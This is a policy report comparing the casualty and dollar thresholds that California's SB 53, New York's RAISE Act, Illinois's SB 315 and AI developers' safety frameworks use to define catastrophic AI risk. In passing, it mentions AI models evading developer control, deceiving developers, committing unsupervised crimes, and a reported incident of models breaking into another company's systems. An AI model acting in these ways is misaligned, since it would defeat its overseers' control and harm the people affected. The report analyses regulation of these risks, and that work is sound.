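# Casualty and damage thresholds for comparing AI harms across risk domains

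## Why measure different AI harms in the same units?

A casualty or damage threshold is a number of deaths, injuries or dollars above which a law or company policy treats a harm as catastrophic. Legislators and AI developers use these thresholds to decide which dangers of advanced AI call for special precautions. The dangers are as different as an engineered disease outbreak, a cyberattack on a power grid, a covert propaganda campaign, and a program that its makers can no longer switch off. Anyone who wants one rule to cover them all has to express them in the same unit, or at least place them on the same scale, a step sociologists call commensuration.

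### The basic terms

The systems discussed here are frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the most advanced existing ones. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, take this definition from the British government and note that the models it covers change over time. Their examples were GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini Ultra, and newer models have since overtaken all three. Because frontier models are general-purpose, the same model can draft a phishing email, explain a laboratory protocol and argue for a candidate, so its developer faces several kinds of harm at once.

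Developers call these families risk domains and assess each one separately. The biological domain is usually grouped with chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. The cyber domain covers attacks on computer systems and anything that depends on them. Persuasion covers the use of a model to manipulate people's beliefs or votes. Loss of control means a model operates outside the effective control of its developer or user. In 2024, Koessler and colleagues still classed it as the more speculative concern.

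Harm is damage, such as people killed, people injured or money lost. Severity is the amount of harm, and likelihood is the chance that it happens within a stated period. Risk combines likelihood and severity, most simply by multiplying them. For example, a yearly chance of one in a thousand of an accident that kills 60 people comes to 0.06 expected deaths a year. A 6% yearly chance of an accident that kills one person comes to the same figure, though regulators in many industries set separate limits for single deaths and for mass deaths.

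Even these definitions slightly favour some harms over others. One international standard defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, which covers gains as well as losses. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) prefer a narrower safety standard based on the probability and severity of harm to people, because they see protecting life and physical integrity as the main goal with frontier AI. That choice is reasonable for a safety engineer, but it makes bodily harm the central concern before anyone has set a threshold.

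Three kinds of threshold are easy to confuse. A harm threshold sets only a level of severity, such as a number of deaths or an amount of damage in dollars. A risk threshold adds likelihood. For example, it might require that a model not raise the yearly chance of a cyberattack of a given cost by more than a given number of percentage points. A capability threshold names something a model can do, such as giving a novice working instructions for a biological weapon, that requires the developer to add safeguards. It sets neither severity nor likelihood. Koessler and colleagues advise companies to rely mainly on capability thresholds for now, because tests of a model's abilities are much more dependable than estimates of risk.

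Capability thresholds still require a unit of harm, however. In the procedure the same authors recommend, a company first decides how much risk it will accept, in deaths or dollars. It then maps the pathways from a model's abilities to that harm and looks for the level of ability at which the estimated risk would pass the limit. The tests that engineers run measure ability, but the level they test for is derived from a limit set in deaths or dollars.

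### Three invented incidents

Suppose a frontier model played a part in each of three incidents. In incident A, a pathogen release kills 60 people. In incident B, a cyberattack causes $4 billion in damage and 3 deaths. In incident C, a covert influence campaign changes the result of an election without causing any deaths or property loss. Suppose also that a rule treats an incident as catastrophic if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. California and New York have enacted rules along these lines.

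| Incident | Deaths | Damage | More than 50 people? | More than $1 billion? | Catastrophic under the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: pathogen release | 60 | none stated | yes | no | yes |
| B: cyberattack | 3 | $4 billion | no | yes | yes |
| C: influence campaign | 0 | none | no | no | no |

An incident qualifies under this threshold if it exceeds any one of the counts, and the counts are not added together. The three deaths in the cyberattack therefore don't affect whether it qualifies. The rule is also not a reliable guide to which incidents are worse. An attack that killed 45 people and did $900 million of damage would fall short on both counts, although it would have killed fifteen times as many people as B and done more than a fifth of the damage.

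The influence campaign (C) falls outside the rule for another reason. Six more deaths would bring the 45-death attack inside it, but a larger influence campaign would still not qualify. Even one that changed election results in ten countries would count as zero deaths and zero dollars. Nobody has measured the harm from the campaign, although the zero in the table looks like a low measurement.

### Gate, ranking and trade-off

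People use a unit of harm to decide whether a rule covers a risk, how to rank risks, and how much to give up for a given gain in safety. A number that works reasonably well for the first purpose can be badly misleading for the other two.

When a threshold serves only as a gate, the legislator has to find one point on each scale beyond which nearly everyone would agree that something terrible has happened, and a round figure is enough. It does not matter whether 60 deaths are much worse than 55, or $4 billion in damage much worse than $2 billion, once both figures are over the threshold. The legislator also does not have to compare deaths with dollars, because each is checked against its own threshold.

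Incidents A and B both meet the threshold, but deciding which one a safety team should work on first requires a way to compare deaths with dollars, which the threshold doesn't provide. Ranking them by multiples of the threshold assumes that 50 deaths and $1 billion are equally bad, and a legislator can write an either-or rule without believing that. On that assumption, the pathogen release (A) comes to 1.2 thresholds (60 divided by 50) and the cyberattack (B) to 4, so B looks more than three times as bad as A. If the team counts deaths alone, the order reverses and A is twenty times as bad as B.

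Likelihood can reverse the order again. If an attack like A has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year and an attack like B has a 1 in 100 chance, the expected deaths are 0.006 a year for A and 0.03 for B. The cyberattack is then the larger risk even when only deaths are counted. A harm threshold doesn't include likelihood, so it can't be used by itself to rank risks.

It may still be possible to rank A and B without putting a price on life. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* follows the philosophical literature in calling values incommensurable when no higher common scale exists on which to compare them, but options can still be comparable for a particular purpose. A health ministry could rank the pathogen release and the cyberattack by how much each strains hospitals, without deciding whether life and property share a deeper scale. That ranking would hold only for that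 purpose, and a finance ministry might well rank them the other way.

Trade-offs require the most from a measure because they depend on small differences. Suppose one safeguard would cut the deaths in A from 60 to 51, and a further safeguard would cut them from 51 to 50. The first would save nine lives but leave the incident in the catastrophic category, while the second would save one life and take the incident out of that category. A developer who cared only about the threshold would fund the second safeguard, but would have no reason to fund the first unless the second was also possible.

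Industries that make such trade-offs openly use different methods. British nuclear regulators, for example, treat a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and as broadly acceptable below one in a million. For risks in between, a common approach is to make the operator reduce the risk until the cost of going further would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. Applying that test requires a view on how much a given reduction in risk is worth, which a threshold of fifty casualties or a billion dollars in damage does not provide.

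### The case for a common unit

The best argument for common units is that companies already compare risk domains implicitly when they divide money, staff and caution among them. Koessler and colleagues argue that if a developer states its cyber and biological risks in the same units, it can hold both to the same limit and spend its safety budget consistently. If it sets capability thresholds for each domain without common units, it may accept far more risk from persuasive models than from autonomous ones without knowing it.

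Percentage increases are no substitute for a common unit, because the same percentage can mean very different amounts of harm. To use their example, a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. Similarly, a board told that a new model raises biological risk by 5% and cyber risk by 20% can't tell which to tackle first until somebody converts both into absolute amounts of harm.

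Accountability is the other large benefit. Once a company has built a model, it has a strong incentive to find the model's risks acceptable. If it has already published a limit in deaths or dollars, outsiders can hold it to that limit. Koessler and colleagues acknowledge two serious objections. A company could make its spending consistent by estimating its risks in common units, without setting a threshold. A firm limit also gives a developer more reason to underestimate its risks, because it can't argue about the limit itself. They suggest that regulators check the estimates or require outside assessors.

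A common unit should also make it harder to lobby for a looser threshold in one domain. If the cyber threshold is defined in its own technical terms, a software company can ask for a looser definition, and few people outside the field will notice what the change would concede. If all domains are measured in deaths and dollars, the company has to ask for a higher number for cyber, and specialists in biological weapons can ask why victims of hacking should matter less. This argument is plausible but untested, and lobbyists could instead try to influence which losses count as damage.

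Rocket launches show both the benefit and the drawback of a shared unit. The American space industry once had separate risk limits, each of 30 in a million, for explosive debris, toxic release and blast. To simplify licensing, it moved to a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together. The permitted total hardly changed, but lower risk from one hazard could now offset higher risk from another. A launch with a debris risk of 80 in a million and no other risk would have failed under the old limits but passes under the new one. Few people would object, since being killed by debris is not obviously better or worse than being killed by gas. The hazards of AI are much less alike, so combining them under a single limit would hide larger differences.

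Harms from different domains also interact. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), the usual methods of quantitative risk assessment come from the insurance industry and work well for risks that translate easily into money, but can miss risks that arise from a combination of other risks or from features of a whole system. If the cyberattack and the pathogen struck in the same week, and the cyberattack took hospital networks offline, the pathogen would probably kill more than 60 people, and adding up two separate estimates would miss the extra deaths.

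### What a common unit does to the things compared

Sociologists have argued that a unit is more than a measuring instrument. The central text is "Commensuration as a Social Process" (1998) by Wendy Espeland and Mitchell Stevens, which defines commensuration as the comparison of different entities according to a common metric. Mennicken and Espeland (2019) keep this definition in *What's New with Numbers?* and describe the 1998 paper as a springboard for later research on the power of metrics.

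Espeland and Stevens argued that commensuration, or measuring different things in the same units, is more than a technicality. *Conflating the map with the territory*, a paper on homicide statistics, quotes at length their argument that commensuration takes a great deal of organisation and discipline, that people come to take this work for granted, and that it changes what they can talk about. In the invented incidents, for example, somebody must decide whether the "60 deaths" beside the pathogen release include a patient who dies of complications eight months later. Somebody must also decide whether the $4 billion beside the cyberattack includes lost sales, ransom payments and overtime for the people who rebuilt the servers. Readers who compare the figures in a table may not think about these decisions.

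They also wrote that commensuration "can render some aspects of life invisible or irrelevant". *Microeconomic forecasting* takes up this line in a study of how Dutch government economists predicted the effects of education reforms. The economists converted proposals such as performance pay for teachers into long-term economic growth. Academic economists complained that this left out the variety of evidence behind the forecasts, while civil servants at the education ministry objected that it left out whether schools could carry out the reforms. The omissions people notice depend partly on their role. A public-health official might find nothing missing from the table of incidents, while an election official would immediately see that the row for C is empty.

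This work also helps explain why thresholds so readily become rankings. The foreword *What Numbers Do* observes that numbers encourage people to treat differences of kind as differences of degree and to rank things. Espeland and Stevens (2008), in *A Sociology of Quantification*, add that people can use the authority of numbers for many purposes. Even if everyone acts in good faith, a figure that a legislator chose to set a statute's scope can therefore end up in a company's slide deck as a measure of how much each danger matters. The figure may still carry the statute's prestige there.

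Espeland and Stevens also stress reactivity, people's tendency to change their behaviour in response to a measure. A developer that must report on mass casualties and large losses will hire people who can estimate them. After a few years it will have good data on pathogens and malware but little on elections, and the lack of data will then look like a reason to leave elections out. Koessler and colleagues allow that regulators may want to begin with harms that are easy to measure, such as deaths, but they warn against neglecting disinformation, discrimination and social disruption as a result, and say that someone will have to develop metrics for them.

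This doesn't rule out common units, but it does mean that choosing one is a value judgment, even in a technical document. *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making* (2022) argues that selecting which rights and impacts go into a common measure already involves weighing them against one another. The rule of 50 people or $1 billion, for example, gives a stolen election no weight. If a legislature chose that weight, people can at least ask it to defend the choice, and Koessler and colleagues regard regulators as the most legitimate bodies to set limits on risk. Where no regulator has done so, companies make the same choice implicitly each time they decide to develop or release a model.

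## What do the California and New York laws count?

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law on 29 September 2025. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. An amendment in March 2026 gave it California's definition of catastrophic risk. Both laws require developers of frontier models to report certain incidents, and require the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. The figures applied earlier to three invented incidents, more than 50 people or more than $1 billion, come from that definition. The rest of the definition can exclude an incident that exceeds either figure.

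### The definition, clause by clause

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of the enacted text, defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work with a frontier model will "materially contribute" to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of three listed things.

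Because the definition concerns a risk, developers apply it to incidents that haven't happened. The words "foreseeable" and "material" take the place of a probability threshold, but the legislature defined neither. If a developer puts the yearly chance of a 60-death incident at one in a thousand, it can't tell from the Act whether that chance is material, and two honest developers could answer differently. HB 3506, a bill in the Illinois General Assembly, refers instead to a "foreseeable and non-trivial" risk, which sounds like a lower bar but is no easier to measure. SB 53 doesn't define "materially contribute" either, but the phrase at least allows the model to be one cause among several.

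Deaths and serious injuries count equally. On a natural reading they are also added together, so 30 deaths and 25 serious injuries make 55 people. A chemical release that blinds 51 people and kills nobody meets the threshold, but one that kills exactly 50 and seriously injures no one else does not. The legislature also left "serious injury" undefined, so a developer has to decide whether, say, a week in hospital with a treatable infection counts. This matters a good deal for biological risks, because an outbreak often makes many more people ill than it kills.

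The dollar threshold covers both tangible and intangible property, so stolen data and ruined software can count as well as burned warehouses. Lost sales and overtime are harder to count because no property has been damaged or lost. If such losses made up half of the $4 billion in the invented cyberattack, a narrow reading that excludes them would leave $2 billion, and the attack would still qualify. A $1.5 billion attack with the same mix would not, because only $750 million would count.

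A separate clause excludes any loss in the value of equity. Without it, an attack that caused almost no other damage could pass the threshold by lowering the share price of a $100 billion company by 1%, which would reduce its market value by $1 billion.

The model must also do at least one of the following:

- give expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
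- act without meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision, in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

These pathways follow the dangers that the legislature named in its findings: AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control.

The definition excludes some risks that meet all of these conditions. Developers can disregard the risk from information that is already public in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (the broader class of general-purpose models that includes frontier models). This exclusion fits the advice of the expert group on frontier models that Governor Gavin Newsom had convened, which wanted legislators to concentrate on the risk that models add to older technologies such as search engines. How much it excludes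 is open to argument. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, by Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, described a clarification in California's earlier bill that counted information as public only if an ordinary person could reasonably obtain it. Calvin's example of a risk that would have remained covered was a model that synthesises obscure virology papers. SB 53 has no such clarification, so a developer could try to argue that the papers were already public.

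The definition also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, so a lawful military operation that used a frontier model and killed thousands of people would not count. The remaining exclusion is for harm that a model causes in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to it. This exclusion seems redundant, because the definition already requires a material contribution.

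### A number and a pathway together

SB 53 requires both the amount of harm and one of the three pathways, but summaries often get this wrong. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* joins the casualty and damage figures to the pathways with "or", as if any one of them were enough. On that reading, a model that gave expert-level help with a nerve agent would pose a catastrophic risk even if the worst foreseeable result were twelve deaths. So would a model whose faulty calculation led engineers to build a bridge that collapsed and killed 90 people. Neither case qualifies under the Act, because the first falls short of the required harm and the second involves none of the pathways.

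Other summaries omit or misstate parts of the definitions. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis for a September hearing, opens by describing catastrophic risks as those causing "more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage". The full definition, which includes serious injury, appears on the next page. Anyone who read only the opening would wrongly conclude that a release with 20 dead and 200 badly hurt falls outside the bill. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) adds a condition to the pathway on evading control, that the evasion show a materially increased catastrophic risk. In the statute, that condition applies to models that deceive their developers and appears in a separate list of reportable incidents.

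The full definition gives these results for the invented incidents and some variations on them, assuming that the developer could have foreseen each one:

| Case | Enough harm? | Pathway? | Within the definition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 60 die in a pathogen release; the model gave expert-level assistance | yes | yes | yes |
| The same release; the model only repeated what public sources already offered | yes | excluded | no |
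| B: a cyberattack does $4 billion in property damage; nobody supervised the model | yes | yes | yes |
| The same attack; human hackers directed the model throughout | yes | no | no |
| 90 die in a bridge collapse after engineers trusted the model's calculation | yes | no | no |
| The model gives expert-level help with a nerve agent that kills 12 | no | yes | no |
| C: a covert campaign changes an election result | no | no | no |

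The supervised cyberattack is probably the most surprising of these. If criminals direct a model at every step, their attack falls outside the definition, however much harm it does. The Act doesn't specify how much direction counts as meaningful supervision. Approving each command clearly would, but setting a goal on Monday and reading the results on Friday may not.

The election campaign also does not fall under any of the listed pathways, so even a new unit for harm to democracy would not bring it in unless the legislature listed manipulation as a pathway too. In the September analysis, the committee's staff discussed deepfakes and persuasive chatbots at some length and warned that such manipulation at scale could undermine democratic institutions, but the definition they were analysing did not cover it.

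### From "mass casualties" to 50 people

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, first tried a different scheme in 2024. An early draft of his SB 1047, analysed by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, measured some harms in casualties and others in dollars. A chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon counted if it caused mass casualties. A cyberattack on critical infrastructure counted if it did at least $500 million of damage, as did autonomous conduct that would be criminal if a human engaged in it. This avoided some comparisons between deaths and dollars, but an attack that shut down hospitals and killed hundreds of patients would have needed $500 million of damage to qualify under the cyberattack clause.

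Legislators later let either casualties or damage count for cyberattacks and autonomous crime under SB 1047. Weapon harms still counted only if they caused mass casualties, according to the list of critical harms in ASIS International's *California’s Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*. A radiological device that emptied a port for a year without hurting anyone would not have qualified. The bill never specified a number for "mass casualties".

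The earlier bill's definition of critical harms had a catch-all for other grave harms to public safety and security "of comparable severity", according to the legal blog Inside Global Tech. No clause in the later laws covers as much beyond deaths and dollar losses. A developer or judge applying the catch-all would have had to decide whether the collapse of a state's voting system, for example, threatens public safety and security, and how it compares with mass casualties. The bill supplied no scale for that comparison. Dropping the clause made the later laws more predictable, but it also excluded any harm that legislators had not thought to list.

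Fortune (2024) reported that the Assembly approved SB 1047 by 41 votes to 9. Newsom vetoed it the following month. He objected to the bill's focus on large, expensive models regardless of how people used them, not to the way it counted harm.

By the following summer, SB 53 had a numerical threshold. The July draft, described in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), set it at death or serious injury for more than 100 people or more than $1 billion in damage to "rights in money or property". Committee staff defended this as a high threshold that would capture "only the most dire situations". That reasoning supports a high number, but it would support 50 or 500 people about as well as 100.

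Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the committee's chair, questioned the figure of 100 at a hearing. "I don't know where you'd get a hundred? That seems like a lot," she told Wiener, according to the San Francisco Public Press. The amendments of 5 September cut the figure to 50. Wiener's communications director, Erik Mebust, said that officials had to make companies understand the consequences of large-scale events, and recalled, "We had to pick a number." When the newspaper asked Wiener about the late amendments, he could not recall many of the details, and his office said it could not explain them.

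A round number is enough for a cutoff, but Mebust's remark is a reason not to read the 50 as an estimate of anything, including the point at which hospitals can no longer cope.

The lower figure made the bill stricter, but most of the other changes between July and September made it looser. The July draft covered a model that could "conduct or assist in" a cyberattack, while the final version covers only attacks that a model carries out with no meaningful human oversight. The July draft also covered other crimes, including any serious or violent felony, that a model committed with "limited human intervention". It let harm add up across a "scheme, or course of conduct", whereas the enacted law requires a single incident. The final version added exclusions for public information, federal activity and equity losses. If a criminal gang used a model's help to rob forty companies of $3 billion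 over six months, the July definition would have covered the case, but the enacted one would not.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, three months before SB 53 reached its final form. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) uses the term "critical harm" instead of "catastrophic risk" and set the threshold at death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion of damages to rights in money or property. California's July draft required more than 100 casualties, so exactly 100 would have qualified only under New York's act.

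The June text had only two pathways. One was the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The other was conduct with no meaningful human intervention that would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a human committed it. The second covered far more crimes than California's short list. Suppose a model with legitimate access to warehouse robots, acting on its own, sets fires that destroy $2 billion of goods. That would be arson, which would have satisfied the June text but is not on California's list. In California, the case would probably depend on whether the model had evaded someone's control.

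Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025 after negotiating changes with lawmakers, and signed the amendment containing those changes on 27 March 2026. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repeals the June text and adopts California's definition, including the figures, pathways, exclusions and the clause on equity. New York's legislative findings now also include California's praise for AI's promise in wildfire forecasting.

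The Illinois General Assembly considered several competing bills. HB 3506 set its threshold at more than 100 people, and the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444) set it at 100 or more, each with $1 billion in damage as the alternative. Governor JB Pritzker signed a different bill, SB 315, in July 2026, and it uses California's figures. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls its definition "virtually identical" to those of California and New York. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as New York's. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first to require independent safety audits.

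| Text | People | Money | What the model must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, passed August 2024, vetoed | "mass casualties", no number | at least $500 million (not for weapons) | weapons; cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; unsupervised crime; or other grave harms of comparable severity |
| SB 53, July 2025 draft | more than 100 killed or seriously injured | more than $1 billion | help with weapons; conduct or assist a cyberattack; commit listed crimes with limited human intervention; evade control |
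| SB 53, enacted September 2025 | more than 50 killed or seriously injured | more than $1 billion | help with weapons; unsupervised cyberattack or listed crimes; evade control |
| RAISE, passed June 2025 | 100 or more killed or seriously injured | at least $1 billion | weapons; unsupervised conduct amounting to a broad range of crimes |
| RAISE, amended March 2026 | as SB 53 | as SB 53 | as SB 53 |
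| Illinois SB 315, signed July 2026 | as SB 53 | as SB 53 | as SB 53 |

The matching figures in California, New York and Illinois are better evidence of copying than of independent support for those figures. A developer that operates in all three states has an obvious interest in a single definition, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* presents the New York amendment as a way to ease compliance across states. Legislators in New York and Illinois therefore didn't need a new argument for the 50-person threshold to adopt it.

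### What the penalties are for

SB 53 allows fines against a company for failing to publish or send a required document, making a false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, failing to report an incident, or breaking its own published safety framework. The fine depends on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. The San Francisco Public Press described the maximum as a penalty for causing a mass-casualty event and calculated a price per life from it, but the fine is for the violation, not the casualties.

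A developer that filed every document and kept to its framework would therefore owe nothing under the Act, even if its model contributed to 1,000 deaths. Victims could still sue under other laws, which the Act leaves in place. Failing to publish a framework could lead to a $1 million penalty even if nobody was hurt. These penalties apply only to large developers, defined as those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. New York's amended penalties work the same way, with a maximum of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Latham & Watkins (2026) give the same two maximums for Illinois.

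The earlier bills tied penalties more closely to harm. After its August 2024 amendments, SB 1047 allowed civil penalties only for violations that caused harm or posed an imminent risk to public safety. These penalties could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30% for repeat offences. The June 2025 version of RAISE prohibited a large developer from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Its 100-person threshold therefore helped determine which models a company could release. In the enacted laws, the 50-person threshold mostly determines which risks a company has to assess, write about and report. A rough number is easier to defend for that purpose, because a company that misjudges a borderline case has written an incomplete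 document but has not necessarily broken a safety rule.

The statute's figures still affect what happens inside a company. SB 53 requires each large developer to describe the thresholds it uses to tell whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, so the figures underlie those thresholds. They also appear in the Act's whistleblower protections, which cover employees responsible for safety who report a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. The definition of catastrophic risk in those protections refers to any foundation model, so an employee of a frontier developer could report a danger from one of its smaller models.

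### Who can change the figures

California's Department of Technology must review SB 53's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and send recommendations to the legislature. It must consider similar thresholds in federal law and international standards, but only to advise on which models and companies the Act should cover. The department is not required to review the definition of catastrophic risk or report problems with its 50-person threshold.

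Newsom's expert group had urged policymakers to keep open the option of changing both the numbers in a threshold and the metrics it uses. Its advice concerned thresholds for deciding which models a law covers, and the legislature followed it only for those thresholds. The case for updating is stronger for computing power than for harms, because developers keep finding ways to build more capable models with less computing power, whereas a death is as bad in 2030 as in 2025. But the list of harms that count could still become outdated if models begin to cause kinds of damage it omits.

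New York set broader terms for review. From 1 January 2028, a new office in the Department of Financial Services must report every year on the incidents it has reviewed and recommend any updates to the act that it thinks necessary, which could include changes to the casualty figure, the damage figure or the list of pathways. The office can also make rules to implement the act and add reporting requirements, but the figures are in the statute, so changing them would take another vote of the legislature. Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, likewise calls for the state's emergency management agency to recommend updates, beginning in 2029.

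Congress could make all of these reviews moot by preempting the state laws. SB 53 does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts it, and Wiley's lawyers say the RAISE Act is in tension with the Trump administration's efforts to replace state laws with comprehensive federal legislation.

Neither California nor New York adjusts its $1 billion damage threshold for inflation, so that threshold will fall in real terms relative to the casualty threshold. At 3% inflation a year, $1 billion in 2035 would buy what about $744 million bought in 2025. A cyberattack could then qualify with roughly a quarter less real damage, while a pathogen release would still have to kill or seriously injure 51 people.

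## How do AI developers define severe harm?

OpenAI uses two very different definitions of severe harm. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a voluntary safety policy, defines severe harm as "the death or grave injury of thousands of people" or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to comply with California's SB 53 and a European code of practice, uses figures close to SB 53's: more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage or losses, from a single incident. The newer document did not replace the higher figures, since OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks when it published the newer one.

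If "thousands" means at least 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion, the voluntary Preparedness Framework's thresholds are about 40 times California's for casualties and 200 times California's for damage. The hypothetical pathogen release, with 60 deaths, is at 3% of the framework's casualty threshold, and the $4 billion cyberattack is at 2% of its damage threshold. Both exceed California's thresholds but don't count as severe harms under the framework.

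OpenAI says it set a high bar for severe harm so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its safeguards also address many lesser harms. This is a reasonable way to divide a safety team's time, but outsiders can't tell how much care a risk of 500 deaths receives, because the company builds its capability thresholds around harms above the bar.

OpenAI's voluntary definition has a higher threshold than California's, but it is broader in some ways. It counts economic damage, including lost business, and doesn't require the harm to come from a single incident. If criminals used a model to commit $300 billion of fraud through thousands of separate thefts over two years, OpenAI's definition would cover the total, while California's would count each theft separately.

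The dollar figure dates back to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* of December 2023, which described the human harm as severe harm to, or the death of, "many individuals". Changing "many" to "thousands" in 2025 made the definition easier to apply, though still not exact. The definition may change again. In August 2026, after its models had broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needed a broader approach than the current framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described a rewrite already in progress.

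### Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, also separates its Frontier Compliance Framework, written for SB 53, from its Responsible Scaling Policy. It keeps the latter as a voluntary statement of best practice, which may go beyond the law or differ from it. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026, the fifth version that year. Anthropic favours California's figures for legislation, and in a June policy proposal it recommended a definition of catastrophic risk in line with SB 53 (Anthropic, 2026).

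Some of Anthropic's 2026 revisions to its voluntary policy changed how it describes dangerous abilities. One threshold concerned models that double the pace of AI progress. In April, Anthropic (2026) explained that readers could take this to mean doubling researchers' productivity, and specified that it meant progress in AI capabilities as a whole. Counting deaths or financial losses would not have resolved this ambiguity. The wording affects which models cross the threshold, because a model might well make researchers twice as productive without doubling overall progress.

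Google DeepMind has declined to give a figure. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) quotes a paper in which the company's researchers described severe harm as "incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity". They added that society, rather than Google DeepMind, should decide whether a given harm is severe. However, the company still has to decide which dangers to test for before each release.

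METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies with published frameworks, including Meta and xAI, in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., December 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, the most risk it will accept. The frameworks often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving a measurable condition.

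OpenAI also scored below 25% on this point, although it had already quantified severe harm. Stelling and colleagues wanted companies to state both the severity and the probability of harm they would tolerate. They argued that a company without a stated tolerance still sets one through its choice of safeguards, where outsiders can't easily examine it, and that an explicit tolerance makes it obvious when the company later relaxes its standards.

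The scores should be treated with some caution because the evaluators work at SaferAI, whose staff had also helped write the model framework used as the benchmark, and because they graded written commitments rather than what companies do. Nuclear regulators also have decades of operating experience. Even a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 39% for risk analysis and evaluation, the lowest such figure among the four areas studied. The evaluation also predates the 2026 documents. Since February 2026, Anthropic's policy has called for Risk Reports that, according to Anthropic, quantify risk across all its deployed models, which might score higher.

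### From a harm to a test

OpenAI chooses its capability thresholds by starting with a threat model, an account of how someone could use a model's abilities to cause severe harm. It then picks a level of ability that would "meaningfully" increase the risk and finds or builds tests that track that ability.

For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI rates a model's capability as High if the model gives people with only basic technical training enough help to create a known threat. Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk before OpenAI releases such a model. A model reaches the next level, Critical, if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can make a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention. At that level, the safeguards must also be in place during development.

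OpenAI sets two capability thresholds in each of three areas (biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement) and describes the harm it is worried about at each threshold. Only one description indicates how many people could be harmed: new biological agents could cause "millions of deaths", far more than OpenAI's definition of severe harm requires. None gives a sum of money. The description for High cyber capability warns that automated attacks may upset the balance between attackers and defenders, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI thinks this could cause thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

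OpenAI's harm figures seem to have had little influence on its capability thresholds. The figures in the Frontier Governance Framework are far lower than those in the voluntary policy, but OpenAI uses almost the same wording for the upper two biological and chemical tiers as it used for High and Critical in 2025, and it repeats the Critical threshold for cyber.

This is reasonably defensible for biology, because the same ability to make a known pathogen could lead to 60 deaths or 6,000, depending on the pathogen and where someone releases it. It is less defensible for cyberattacks, because causing $1 billion of damage presumably takes much less skill than causing $200 billion.

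The definitions omit probability, which is a bigger problem than the size of their figures. Suppose ten groups a year try to carry out a biological attack that would kill 5,000 people, and a model raises each group's chance of success from 0.1% to 0.5%. Expected deaths rise from 50 to 250 a year. If each chance were a hundred times smaller, expected deaths would rise from 0.5 to 2.5 a year. Both cases have the same harm per successful attack and the same fivefold increase in the chance of success. A laboratory test comparing novices with and without the model might give the same result in both cases, because an attack's success also depends on whether real attackers can obtain materials, avoid the police and release the pathogen effectively.

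OpenAI says it estimates the probability and severity of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Its Frontier Governance Framework gives neither those estimates nor the highest probability the company would accept. The framework describes the tests as proxies and leaves the final decision to a "holistic judgment". Outsiders can therefore check whether a model passed a test, but not whether the risk is below the limit the test is supposedly based on.

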